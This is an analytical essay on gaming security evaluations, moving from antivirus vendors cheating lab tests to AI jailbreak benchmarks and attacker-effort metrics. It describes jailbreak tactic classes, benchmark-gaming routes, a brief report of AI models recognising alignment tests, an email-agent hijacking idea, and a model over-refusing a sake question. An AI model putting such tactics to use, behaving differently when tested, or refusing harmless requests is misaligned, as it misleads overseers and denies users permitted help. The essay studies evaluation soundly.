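The ways to manipulate an AIVSS score are hypothetical, but antivirus testers have documented companies raising a security score without making their products safer. AV-Comparatives in Austria, AV-TEST in Germany and Virus Bulletin in the UK test antivirus programs and certify those that do well. Good results help sales, so vendors want to do well in the tests as well as stop malware. In spring 2015 the three laboratories penalised two Chinese companies, Qihoo 360 and Tencent, about a week apart.

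### What Qihoo submitted

Qihoo's program contained four engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. One came from another company, Bitdefender, and one, QVM, was Qihoo's own. The laboratories' joint statement, *AV‐Comparatives, AV‐TEST and Virus Bulletin comment on allegations of inappropriate behavior* (2015), reports that every product Qihoo submitted had the Bitdefender engine on and QVM off. As far as the laboratories could tell, users in Qihoo's main markets got a version with Bitdefender off and QVM on. According to the test data, this version would protect users considerably less and probably raise more false alarms.

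Users could change these settings, but most people never do, so most tests use the defaults. Qihoo had therefore earned its certificates with a set-up that most of its users probably never ran. Testers might not have discovered this by downloading the program from Qihoo's website, because Qihoo had also posted the test configuration on pages that looked public.

Qihoo told the laboratories that it had adjusted some settings for testing, such as sending cloud lookups to servers nearer the laboratories. It confirmed the difference in engines only after several requests. It publicly called the charges "without merit", as Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* reports. The laboratories revoked all of Qihoo's certificates and rankings for the year so far. Qihoo then announced that it would stop taking part in their tests, according to the South China Morning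 Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

### Tencent's list of file names

Tencent gave testers the same program as its users but gamed a different score, AV-TEST's measure of how much an antivirus program slows a computer down. AV-TEST's chief executive, Andreas Marx, said in iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* that AV-TEST became suspicious because Tencent's speed had improved so much from one month to the next. It found that the program skipped any file with a name on a built-in list, such as AcroRd32.exe, the file that runs Adobe's Acrobat Reader. The list contained exactly the programs in AV-TEST's benchmark, including some obscure ones. When AV-TEST renamed those programs, Tencent's performance dropped significantly.

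Virus Bulletin found the list in all recent public versions. In a statement quoted in *Another anti-virus vendor caught cheating in independent tests* (Cluley, 2015), it warned that the list did little for normal users and could weaken their protection. Malware with a listed name could get past the scanner.

AV-TEST changed the programs in its benchmark from month to month, but Tencent's list changed to match. John Hawes of Virus Bulletin told The Register that keeping anything secret was very difficult because the software sent so much data back to Tencent (*Tencent stripped of antivirus rankings for cheating on tests*, 2015).

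The laboratories revoked the affected certificates. Tencent still appeared in AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test March-June 2015* (2015), with a protection rate of 99.7% over 1,895 test cases. The list was there to raise the speed score, and a protection test would reveal its danger only if some of the test's malware happened to have a listed name. A buyer could therefore have seen excellent scores for both speed and protection without learning about the vulnerability.

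One commenter on Cluley's article, who had developed antivirus software 25 years earlier, blamed the testers. He argued that giving the files random names would take seconds, and that testers should never accept a program from its vendor. Random names would have defeated Tencent's list, but vendors have other ways to recognise a test. *Anti-malware testing undercover* (Corrons and Zwienenberg, 2016) describes products that detected certain malware only when the file was named after its hash, a code computed from its contents, because some testers name their samples that way. A vendor can also identify a tester's computer by its licence key or internet address and change the program's behaviour remotely. Corrons and Zwienenberg worked for antivirus vendors and collected some of their cases from testers.

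In the Qihoo investigation, the laboratories found flags naming test laboratories inside products from Qihoo, Tencent and Baidu. They accepted Tencent's and Baidu's explanations and found no evidence of a significant advantage. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI models can sometimes recognise tests too. Its finding concerns alignment tests, which examine a model's own conduct rather than its resistance to attackers.

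### The rules that followed, and vendors that left

The laboratories promised stricter controls but gave few details. In 2018 the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include both testers and vendors, adopted the *Testing Protocol Standard for the Testing of Anti-Malware Solutions*. It sets out how testers and vendors should behave and what they must tell each other about a test. AMTSO's *Documents* page also lists guidelines for testing agentic security products, adopted in September 2026.

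A tester can also state on a certificate which configuration it covers. In October 2017, AV-TEST issued two certificates for the same version of Qihoo's program, one for the default engine and one for the Avira and Bitdefender engines. Users could then check which certificate applied to their settings.

Qihoo's absence from testing was short. It was back in Virus Bulletin's reports by April 2016, according to Virus Bulletin's *Qihoo 360 Antivirus in VB100*.

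Vendors can also leave a test without being accused of anything. MITRE, a US non-profit, evaluates security products by imitating the methods of real hacking groups. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks stayed out of its 2025 evaluation, saying they wanted to put their resources into products and customers instead. MITRE replied that it would revive a forum for consulting vendors in 2026. Buyers could not use the 2025 evaluation to compare these three, which are among the largest vendors, with those that took part. A tester that relies on voluntary participation has to keep the test hard enough to be informative without driving vendors away.

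### How AILuminate turns responses into a grade

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium best known for measuring how fast computers run AI models, has built something closer to a certificate for AI. Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate Security*, describe version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. It tests chat models, not agents, in four steps:

1. The testers send the model 1,200 prompts that invite harmful answers, in 12 categories such as hate and violent crime.
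2. A judge, which is itself a language model, labels each response as safe or unsafe.
3. A program rewrites every prompt with each of a set of jailbreak tactics, such as role-play or translation into another language, and sends the results to the model.
4. The same judge labels the new responses.

The model gets one grade for its ordinary responses and another for its responses under attack. Most grade boundaries are multiples of the unsafe response rate of a reference system, a small open-weight model that performs well. The percentages in MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* imply that this rate is about 15.4%.

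| Grade | Unsafe share compared with the reference | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Fixed limit | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to half | Up to 7.7% |
| Good | Half to one and a half times | 7.7% to 23.1% |
| Fair | One and a half to three times | 23.1% to 46.3% |
| Poor | Three times or more | 46.3% or more |

A buyer might not expect "Good" to include a model whose responses are unsafe more than a fifth of the time. The grade also depends on the choice of reference. A model whose responses are unsafe 20% of the time is Good, but it would be Fair if MLCommons chose a reference system with half as many unsafe responses. But the bands discourage readers from overinterpreting tiny differences, and MLCommons can raise the standard as models improve.

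The tactics are all publicly known. They wrap the harmful request in a story or a false authorisation, or disguise it with a code or another language. Version 0.5 leaves out attacks that search for effective wording, so it is a static benchmark, and a developer may already have trained the model against the same tactics. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this. They want developers to improve against known classes of jailbreak, and don't present the grade as a measure of risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

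Each test also consists of a single message. Cisco, which sells AI security products, reported in 2026 that single-turn and multi-turn results differ by up to 55 percentage points. A grade based on single messages may therefore be a poor guide to a model's robustness in a long conversation.

### Results for 39 models

The headline measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without an attack − share of safe responses under attack

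Across 39 models, the average share of safe responses fell 19.8 percentage points under attack, from 79.9% to 60.1%, and every model did worse. No model was graded Excellent even without an attack, and the three graded Very Good fell to Good or lower under attack. Twenty-nine models dropped one grade, six dropped two, and four kept theirs. Five other models, which accept images as well as text, lost 25.3 points on average, although one of them did slightly better under attack.

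Goel and colleagues don't name the models. MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks is to test only open-weight models and report the results anonymously. The engineers also wanted to test as many models as possible in the time they had, so they didn't check that each one was working correctly in the benchmark. A bad result might reflect a faulty set-up, and it would be unfair to name the company.

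This makes version 0.5 useful for studying the method but not for choosing a model. In *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, MLCommons planned a full version with public leaderboards for the first quarter of 2026. In June 2026 the benchmark's page still listed only the 39 anonymous results.

The judge is another reason for caution. Goel and colleagues tested it on a set of 921 labelled items, which they altered with the jailbreak tactics. It missed 17.1% of unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. If those error rates hold for the 39 models, the correction from Chouldechova and colleagues gives

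true unsafe share under attack = (0.399 − 0.297) / (0.829 − 0.297) = 0.19

So the average unsafe share under attack may be closer to 19% than to the reported 40%.

These errors may also inflate the gap. Goel and colleagues use the same judge for both halves of the test to make them comparable, but it can be less accurate on one half than on the other. It must raise fewer false alarms on ordinary responses, because it flagged at most 7.7% of them for the three models graded Very Good. If it wrongly flagged 7.7% of a perfectly safe model's ordinary responses and 29.7% of its responses under attack, the model would have a Resilience Gap of 22 points even though no jailbreak had worked. That is more than the reported average of 19.8 points, and the published error rates are not enough to determine how much of that average is real. Goel and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for a draft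 but not accurate enough for version 1.0.

The under-attack score is also an unweighted average over all the tactics. The two most effective tactics had a large impact, and the weakest had almost none. If one tactic cuts a model's safe share by 40 points and three others do nothing, the gap is 10 points, although an attacker would use the one that works. Adding weak tactics to the test therefore makes every model look more resilient.

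The share of prompts for which at least one tactic works is a closer measure of what an attacker can achieve. MLCommons records the result of every tactic on every prompt, so it could calculate this share, but it would need a better judge first. The test has at least 19 tactics, so with a 29.7% false alarm rate and independent errors, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 99.9% of the prompts.

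### A smaller gap on a less safe system

The Resilience Gap can also rank models in the wrong order when every measurement is perfect, as in this hypothetical example.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe without an attack | 95% (Very Good) | 50% (Poor) |
| Safe under attack | 70% (Fair) | 45% (Poor) |
| Resilience Gap | 25 points | 5 points |

B's gap is a fifth of A's, but B is more dangerous in both conditions. Half of B's responses are unsafe before anyone attacks it, so a jailbreak has fewer safe responses to turn unsafe. Counting how many grades each model drops doesn't help, because A drops two grades while B already has the lowest grade and can't drop further.

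Dividing the gap by the original safe share doesn't solve the problem either. A loses 26% of its safe responses and B loses 10%, so B still looks better. A buyer who expects attacks should compare the safe shares under attack, which are 70% for A and 45% for B.

The same thing happened between categories in the real results. Under attack, the average share of safe responses fell 6.4 points for sexual content, from 59.3% to 52.9%, and 25.7 points for hate, from 88.9% to 63.2%. The models were safer on hate both with and without an attack, yet the gap for hate was four times as large. Goel and colleagues number the 39 anonymous models from the smallest change to the largest, so a reader could easily mistake the first model for the safest.

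The gap would be a risky target because a developer could meet it by making the model worse. Goel and colleagues suggest that organisations set a maximum gap for each category and require a model to stay within it before release. If the limit were 10 points, model A would fail and B would pass. But if A gave safe answers to only 75% of ordinary prompts and still to 70% under attack, its gap would shrink from 25 points to 5, and A would pass.

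Goel and colleagues partly guard against this by publishing both safe shares alongside the gap. The gap helps developers diagnose what to fix, since a large one suggests that a model refuses plainly worded harmful requests but not disguised ones.

### Which rules prevent tuning

Testers have four main defences against companies that tune a product to the test. The table applies them to the two antivirus cases.

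| Rule | Qihoo's test settings | Tencent's list of file names |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the test material | No effect, because the better engine helped against any malware | Would have worked if the software hadn't reported back to Tencent |
| Change the material each round | No effect | Failed, because the list changed too |
| Test the product that users get | Would have worked with copies from Qihoo's main markets | No effect, because users had the same program |
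| Penalise offenders | Qihoo lost its certificates and left the tests | Tencent lost the affected certificates |

No single rule would have dealt with both companies, so a tester needs several.

AILuminate relies mostly on secrecy. Goel and colleagues took the 1,200 prompts in version 0.5 from a public practice set, but plan to use hidden ones in version 1.0. They also withhold the attacks and their source papers, but describe the attacks privately to the owners of the tested models. The safety research group FAR.AI also withholds the attacks behind its leaderboard. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to memorise a test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the attacks are any good.

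Secrecy is also harder to keep when testing commercial models than open-weight ones. A tester can run an open-weight model on a computer that its developer doesn't control, but testing a model that runs only on the developer's servers means sending the developer every prompt. Corrons and Zwienenberg describe a similar leak in antivirus testing, where one vendor licenses its engine and cloud service to another. If the licensee's product is tested first, the engine's owner can learn which malware the engine missed and add detection before its own product is tested. Many agents run on another company's model, so testing an agent can reveal the attacks to that company. Organisers may also share attacks deliberately, as Gray Swan does with AI developers.

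Changing the attacks between rounds works only if developers can't learn the new ones before the test. But testers could detect tuning with little extra work by adapting AV-TEST's renaming of files. They could keep each jailbreak's technique and change its wording, names and format. If a model resists the original attacks much better than the altered ones, it has probably learned to recognise the originals.

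For an agent, testing what users get means opening an ordinary customer account, keeping the default settings, and recording the date and version. But testing the default settings can affect how vendors choose them. Corrons and Zwienenberg report that some well-known vendors chose defaults that did well in tests, then advised their customers to change them for better protection. A tester could also run an agent with its developer's recommended settings, and the developer should have to publish both results.

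Penalties work better when testers act together. Corrons and Zwienenberg describe a vendor that failed a certification test and offered the tester a large sum for the certificate anyway. The tester refused, and the vendor soon got a certificate elsewhere. Qihoo would have found that harder because three leading laboratories sanctioned it at once. Other vendors have threatened to sue testers over bad results, or asked for a private test to be published only if the results were good. A tester can prevent this selective publication by requiring the vendor to agree to publication before the test starts.

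None of these rules covers how someone combines honest results into one score. Corrons and Zwienenberg describe two magazines in different countries that used the same laboratory's results. The vendors that came first and last in one magazine swapped places in the other. The second magazine's winner was spending heavily on advertising there. The magazines could choose how much each part of the test counted, so a tester who wants an honest ranking should publish the weights before anyone has seen the results.

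## FAR.AI's leaderboard of dollars per jailbreak

In July 2026 FAR.AI launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which reports how much an attacker must spend to succeed instead of how often attacks work. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one, if one exists, would cost more than $14,000.

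A jailbreak counts as universal here if it gets useful answers to at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

The leaderboard covers misuse by users, not the hijacking of agents. Each test is a chat message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and the model has no task to carry out. The dollar figures therefore don't measure the difficulty of hijacking an email assistant, which may be much easier. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, tells the host that he got an email from the host's Claude assistant and was tempted to ask it for the host's most embarrassing message. That attack has to work only once, on one request. But hijacking can be harder in one way, because someone who plants an injection often doesn't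 see the agent's replies, while FAR.AI's attacker sees every reply.

The method can also be applied to agents. A tester could replace the harmful requests with goals such as getting the agent to forward invoices, and count the cost of each agent run.

### How FAR.AI searches for jailbreaks

Most jailbreak techniques fail on their own but work better in combination. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and forums:

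- 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request, such as a document with a gap for the model to fill in
- 21 additions, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 ways to transform the content, such as encoding it or turning it into an image
- 6 follow-up messages

These allow more than 100 million valid combinations. FAR.AI drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced attacker on its staff put together another 500 from blocks that tend to work.

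Running all 1,500 combinations on all 360 requests would have taken more than two million tests for four models, so FAR.AI used three stages. A combination first had to work on 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 54 of the domain's full 72. Half of the 72 are technical requests that don't mention a purpose, and the other half openly state a harmful aim.

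| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than about $14,000 |

A jailbreak of Grok 4.5 that works in at least one domain costs $58, but FAR.AI found none that works in biology. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is therefore wrong to describe $58 as enough for an attack that works in every domain tested.

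### From a search to a price

FAR.AI calculated the table's average for Grok 4.5 by dividing the roughly $3,650 it spent on the random search by 63. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it divided about $5,000 by 18.

Timm and colleagues also estimate, for each domain, what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would spend. This attacker draws combinations at random and tries each on 8 requests. If a combination works on at least 4, the attacker extends the test to 103 requests, and stops at the first combination that passes this longer test. A standard sample-size calculation shows that 103 requests are enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker one and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger.

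expected cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (n / W) × d

Here c is the average price of one test, s is the share of combinations that pass the quick check, and n is the number of combinations in the search. W is the number expected to pass both tests, so n / W is the number of combinations the attacker tries per success. The last factor, d, corrects for near-duplicates.

Suppose each test costs 5 cents, 10% of combinations pass the quick check, and 20 of 1,000 would pass both tests. The attacker then runs 17.5 tests per combination on average and needs 50 combinations, which costs $43.75. If d is 2, the estimate doubles to $87.50.

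Each combination adds its probability of passing the long test to W, so W is not a plain count of the jailbreaks found. Before calculating that probability, Timm and colleagues adjust the combination's success rate. They treat rates of 50% or less as zero and rates of 90% or more as 100%. In between, they lower rates below about 77% and raise those above it. By my calculation from their formula, a combination that works on exactly 75% of requests has a little over a one-in-three chance of passing, and one that works on 80% has about a 97% chance.

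The correction d measures how many building blocks the successful combinations share:

overlap of two combinations = blocks in both / blocks in either

Blocks that every combination contains don't count. For k equally good jailbreaks with an average overlap of r, the correction works out as

d = 1 + (k − 1) × r

The value of d is 1 for ten jailbreaks with nothing in common and 10 for ten copies of one jailbreak, so the formula prices the ten copies as a single jailbreak.

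Timm and colleagues argue that a group of similar jailbreaks is harder to find than the same number of varied ones. This makes sense for an attacker who has to invent techniques. But the attacker in their formula draws from a fixed pool, and if 10 of 1,000 combinations work, that attacker needs about 100 draws to find one, whether or not the ten resemble each other. The correction for similarity therefore overstates this attacker's cost. It is more useful to a developer, who may be able to fix ten similar vulnerabilities at once.

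With the correction, the estimates by domain are:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | More than $14,200 |
| Biological | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 | More than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | More than $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | More than $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | More than $14,200 |

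Of the four domains in which Grok 4.5 was jailbroken, cyber is the most expensive to jailbreak, yet *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists it as the cheapest, at $24. The two figures probably come from different formulas. If Grok's cyber jailbreaks were numerous but very similar, a plain average would make them look cheap and the correction would make them look expensive. Whatever the reason, the two figures come from the same experiment but lead to opposite conclusions about whether cyber is Grok's weakest domain.

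### Where the $14,200 comes from

If no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues instead apply the rule of three and set W to 3. With n = 1,000, the attacker then tests at least 333 combinations on average. A bound of $14,200 therefore implies a cost of about $42.60 per test.

The $14,200 is a limit on the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay less. If 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about a quarter of attackers would find a working one within their first 100 tries, for less than a third of that amount. The limit also covers only combinations of FAR.AI's 67 building blocks.

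The $42.60 has a bigger problem. Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 whether an attacker uses the quick check or skips it and runs 103 tests on every combination. By their own formula, the quick check should make a fruitless search far cheaper, because nearly every combination drops out after 8 tests. At the same price per test, the bound would be 8/103 of $14,200, or about $1,100. The published figure seems to include the cost of all 103 tests for nearly every combination.

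The bound is also the same for every model, even though their prices differ. Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 both get $14,200 in biology, but FAR.AI spent only about $3.65 to test a combination on Grok across all five domains. So the $14,200 can't be based on each model's own price.

### How much of the spread is resistance

The $14,200 figure is about 245 times the $58 figure. Because FAR.AI publishes the counts, we can separate how rarely attacks work from how much they cost to try.

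| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Models with no jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks per 1,000 combinations | 63 | 18 | At most 3 |
| Combinations per jailbreak | 16 | 56 | At least 333 |
| Cost of testing one combination | $3.65 | $5.00 | $42.60 |
| Cost per jailbreak | $58 | $278 | At least $14,200 |

Resistance accounts for a factor of at least 21 (63 divided by 3) in the gap in cost per jailbreak between Grok 4.5 and the two strongest models. The cost of testing a combination accounts for another factor of about 12. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap is about 51-fold, which is a factor of at least 6 from resistance multiplied by 8.5 from testing costs.

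FAR.AI doesn't publish its price per test, but the spending implies upper limits. Each combination went through at least 40 tests in the first stage, 8 for each domain, so a test cost at most about 9 cents on Grok 4.5 and 12.5 cents on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the $42.60 bound covers 103 tests, it works out to about 41 cents per test. In that case, the factor of 12 is the product of a factor of at least 4.5 from the price per test and a factor of at most 2.6 from the number of tests.

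The cost difference between the two weaker models mostly reflects a difference in robustness. Gemini costs 4.8 times as much to break as Grok, with a factor of 3.5 coming from having fewer jailbreaks and a factor of 1.4 from being more expensive to test.

The strong models still look strong. A 21-fold difference is large, and it is a minimum because the true number of working combinations could be zero. But FAR.AI's description of the spread as "over a hundredfold" overstates what the experiment showed about resistance. The number of combinations per jailbreak would have been a better headline figure, with the dollar cost next to it.

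### How stable the number is

Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their formula and found that the order of the models never changed, but the dollar amounts did. Depending on the quick check, the median cost across domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to about $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The choice of attacker matters even more. Of the expert's combinations, 77% worked on Grok 4.5 and 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random ones. An attacker with that expert's experience would need one or two tries against Grok and two or three against Gemini. The gap in resistance between the two models also shrinks, from 3.5-fold to 1.7-fold. The $278 price of breaking Gemini applies to an attacker who chooses combinations at random.

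A single figure can also hide that a model's safeguards got stronger against some attacks and weaker against others. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of biological jailbreaks among the expert's combinations fell from ten to zero. In the other four domains, the newer model had about as many jailbreaks or more, and random search found more overall.

Gleave suggests that biology is ahead because developers started there and because harmful biology requests are easier to separate from harmless ones. FAR.AI's results without any jailbreak fit this explanation. On both weaker models, filters blocked at least 80% of the biological requests before the model answered, but none of the explosives requests.

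The judge may also have helped. Timm and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini score whether each answer complied, stayed on topic and contained enough of the harmful points on a checklist. When they compared its verdicts with human labels on 600 answers, they found that it rarely raised false alarms (2.3%) but missed 24.7% of the true successes on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3.

A miss rate that high can push a working jailbreak below the 75% threshold. If the judge misses 24% of successes at random, a jailbreak that works every time scores about 76% and barely passes, while one that works on 90% of requests scores under 70% and fails. In biology the judge missed a third, so a perfect jailbreak would score about 67%. The errors probably aren't random, though, since ten combinations did pass the biology threshold on Grok 4.3. The judge may mostly miss borderline answers, which strong jailbreaks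 produce less often. Still, the counts for the weaker models are likely too low, and a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero in cyber, where the judge missed 11%.

The judge's miss rate on the strongest models is unknown. The sample contained 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the models on the leaderboard. People first labelled five GPT-5.5 answers as successes, all of which the judge had missed, but reclassified all five as failures in a blind second review, which left no true successes to test the judge on. I don't think this threatens the ranking, because the judge would have to miss nearly every success to report none where there were hundreds.

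### How a developer could game it

The obvious way to game the score is to patch the listed techniques. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication so they could improve their safeguards, and Gleave says developers can retrain an external filter quickly and cheaply once they know about a jailbreak. Blocking the exact prompts from the test wouldn't help much, because the 67 blocks they are built from can be combined in 100 million ways. But the expert relied on a small set of those blocks, and a filter that recognised them could bring the count close to zero without stopping a new technique.

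FAR.AI wants developers to patch these techniques, so a better score would partly reflect a real gain in robustness. To keep the test informative, FAR.AI withholds details from the public, has held some attacks back, and plans to revise the attacks and add new models. Comparing a new model's resistance to the shared attacks with its resistance to the held-back ones would also help.

A developer could also raise its score by raising its prices. The cost estimate is proportional to the price of a test, so doubling prices doubles the score, provided attackers still find at least one jailbreak. An ordinary price cut makes a model look easier to break. Even a good filter can lower this part of the score, because a request blocked before the model responds uses no output tokens. Counting tests instead of dollars would remove the problem.

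A third way is to refuse too much. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and switched him to an older model. He expects developers to refuse broadly in areas that bring them little revenue, which is harder in cybersecurity because ordinary programming looks so similar to hacking. FAR.AI's score includes no harmless requests, so refusing them doesn't lower a model's score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that counts unnecessary refusals against a model by measuring both refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones.

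The 75% threshold can be gamed as well. FAR.AI divides the technical requests in each domain equally among six subtopics. If the openly harmful requests are divided the same way, a developer could block two subtopics completely, and no jailbreak would work on more than 67% of the domain. None would then count as universal, even if one always worked on the other four subtopics. Blocking those two would not stop a terrorist who needs help with one of the other four.

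### A pass mark alongside the price

FAR.AI published a pass-or-fail rule, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, together with the leaderboard. Under this rule, no known or easily discoverable combination of the listed techniques should reliably get a model to give practical help in the five domains. Developers can meet it with defences their competitors already use, such as input and output filters and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

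The rule is designed so that failing it proves a model lacks safeguards that others have, but a model that passes may still be insecure. This design suits a test that can only understate vulnerability, and it makes the price per test irrelevant. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet this rule. Governments would first need to define "reliably", since a contract that used the 75% threshold would also have the weakness with subtopics.

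A pass mark gives little information about models above it, and the top of the leaderboard has the same limitation. FAR.AI also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreaks, so four of its seven models tied at zero from the start. A buyer can't use these results to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, or to see whether either company's newer model is harder to break than its older one.

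By November there were newer models to compare. Gray Swan reports that jailbreak attempts seeking help with chemical weapons succeed 5.7% of the time on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's model is still harder to jailbreak, but these are success rates per attempt, and nobody can convert them into FAR.AI's dollars per jailbreak. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for biological weapons is 6.2%, so this test doesn't show the advantage in biology that FAR.AI found in its predecessor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

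### Attackers who adapt

The leaderboard leaves out all adaptive attacks, which adjust to the target. FAR.AI's combinations are fixed before the test, and the follow-up messages are the same whatever the model answers. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive searches can be particularly effective against the strongest models, but each search needs many queries to the live target, which would be too expensive across so many combinations and requests. They have left adaptive searches for a later version.

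So "none found" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol means they passed a large static test. Gleave says his team can still find universal jailbreaks in all of these companies' models with enough effort, though the leading ones take weeks. Breaking them therefore has a finite cost, most of which may be for an expert's time rather than query fees.

An attacker with a narrower aim may need much less. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office got past the safeguards of four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking a power grid and building an explosive. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) names the platforms as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and says the investigators needed less than half a day. They ran their tests in May,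 before FAR.AI's, so they may have used weaker models. Like an attacker with a single target, they also didn't need a technique that works on three quarters of a domain.

FAR.AI's dollar figures cover only the cost of queries, whereas the UK AI Security Institute counts the hours experts need to find a jailbreak, as Davies explains in *State of Jailbreaks*.

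## Expert hours and computation as measures of attacker effort

Attackers also spend time and computation, and older branches of security have long measured both. Cryptographers call the computation needed to break a cipher its work factor. If the best attack on a cipher with a 128-bit key is to try keys one at a time, an attacker has to test 2^127 of them on average. A machine that tests a billion billion keys a second would need more than five trillion years.

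Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the design. As Nasr and colleagues explain, cryptographers also define security against every possible attacker within some limit on computation, rather than against a list of known attacks. Nobody can yet do this for a language model, so the measured effort of breaking one is only the effort of whichever attack, among those tried, took the least.

### Attack potential in Common Criteria

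Common Criteria is an international standard for certifying the security of hardware and software. Government bodies in 12 countries contributed to its current evaluation manual, *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022). Common Criteria published corrections to that edition in *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 and CEM:2022* (2025).

The manual rates an attack by its "attack potential", the effort needed to find a weakness and exploit it. An evaluator picks a level for each of five factors and adds up the points for those levels. For example, an evaluator could rate a jailbreak from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* that took an expert just over seven hours to develop.

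| Factor | What it covers | The seven-hour jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | From less than a day to more than six months | Less than a day |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert or multiple experts | Expert |
| Knowledge of the product | From public information to secrets that only a few people know | Public, if the tester had no inside information |
| Window of opportunity | How long the attacker has access to the product | Unlimited, if anyone can open an account |
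| Equipment | The hardware and software the attack needs | An ordinary computer |

On these assumptions, the jailbreak gets the lowest rating on everything except expertise. An attack that took ten minutes would get the same rating for elapsed time, because the scale has to cover attacks that take months.

The total places an attack on a scale of Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High and beyond High. A product tested at the third of the manual's five levels has to resist attackers with Enhanced-Basic potential. It can pass with known weaknesses if exploiting them takes at least Moderate potential. A certificate of this kind therefore shows how capable an attacker the product is supposed to withstand, which an attack success rate alone doesn't.

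The factors can partly replace one another. An expert may need less time than a layman, and better equipment can make up for less expertise. Evaluators following the manual count the combination that takes less effort, so a developer can't earn a better rating by pointing to a slow method when a quick one exists.

According to the manual, the point values are "not mathematically proven", and evaluators may have to adjust them for each type of technology. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published separate guidance for a single class of hardware, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025). Agents would also need their own values, with much finer time steps below one day.

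### How long an expert needs

AISI measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. In its best-known comparison, which covers biological misuse, they took 10 minutes on one system and seven hours on another released six months later. The UK government called this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

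Two systems are weak evidence for that conclusion. AISI doesn't name them, and it refers only to "an expert red-teamer", without saying how many people took part or whether anyone repeated the tests. In the 10-minute test, the tester applied an attack that was already public instead of searching for a new one. A tester who hadn't heard of it might have needed hours, and the first system would have looked much stronger.

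Even two genuine searches would leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose one person attacks each system, and their chance of success on that system stays the same from minute to minute. If one search takes 40 times as long as the other, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio of average search times runs from about 1 to 1,560. The system that took longer is very probably harder to break, but it could plausibly be twice as hard or a thousand times as hard.

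Davies, who leads AISI's red team, calls time to attack "a pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. In the same talk, he reported that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. That 30-fold difference is nearly as large as the difference between the two systems. Among recent models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

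Davies attributes the gains mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers, rather than to smarter models. Results from Gray Swan's 2025 contest support this explanation. The AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a standard test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. Companies concentrate their safeguards on a few dangerous subjects, so a single number of hours for a whole model would not show where they have not invested.

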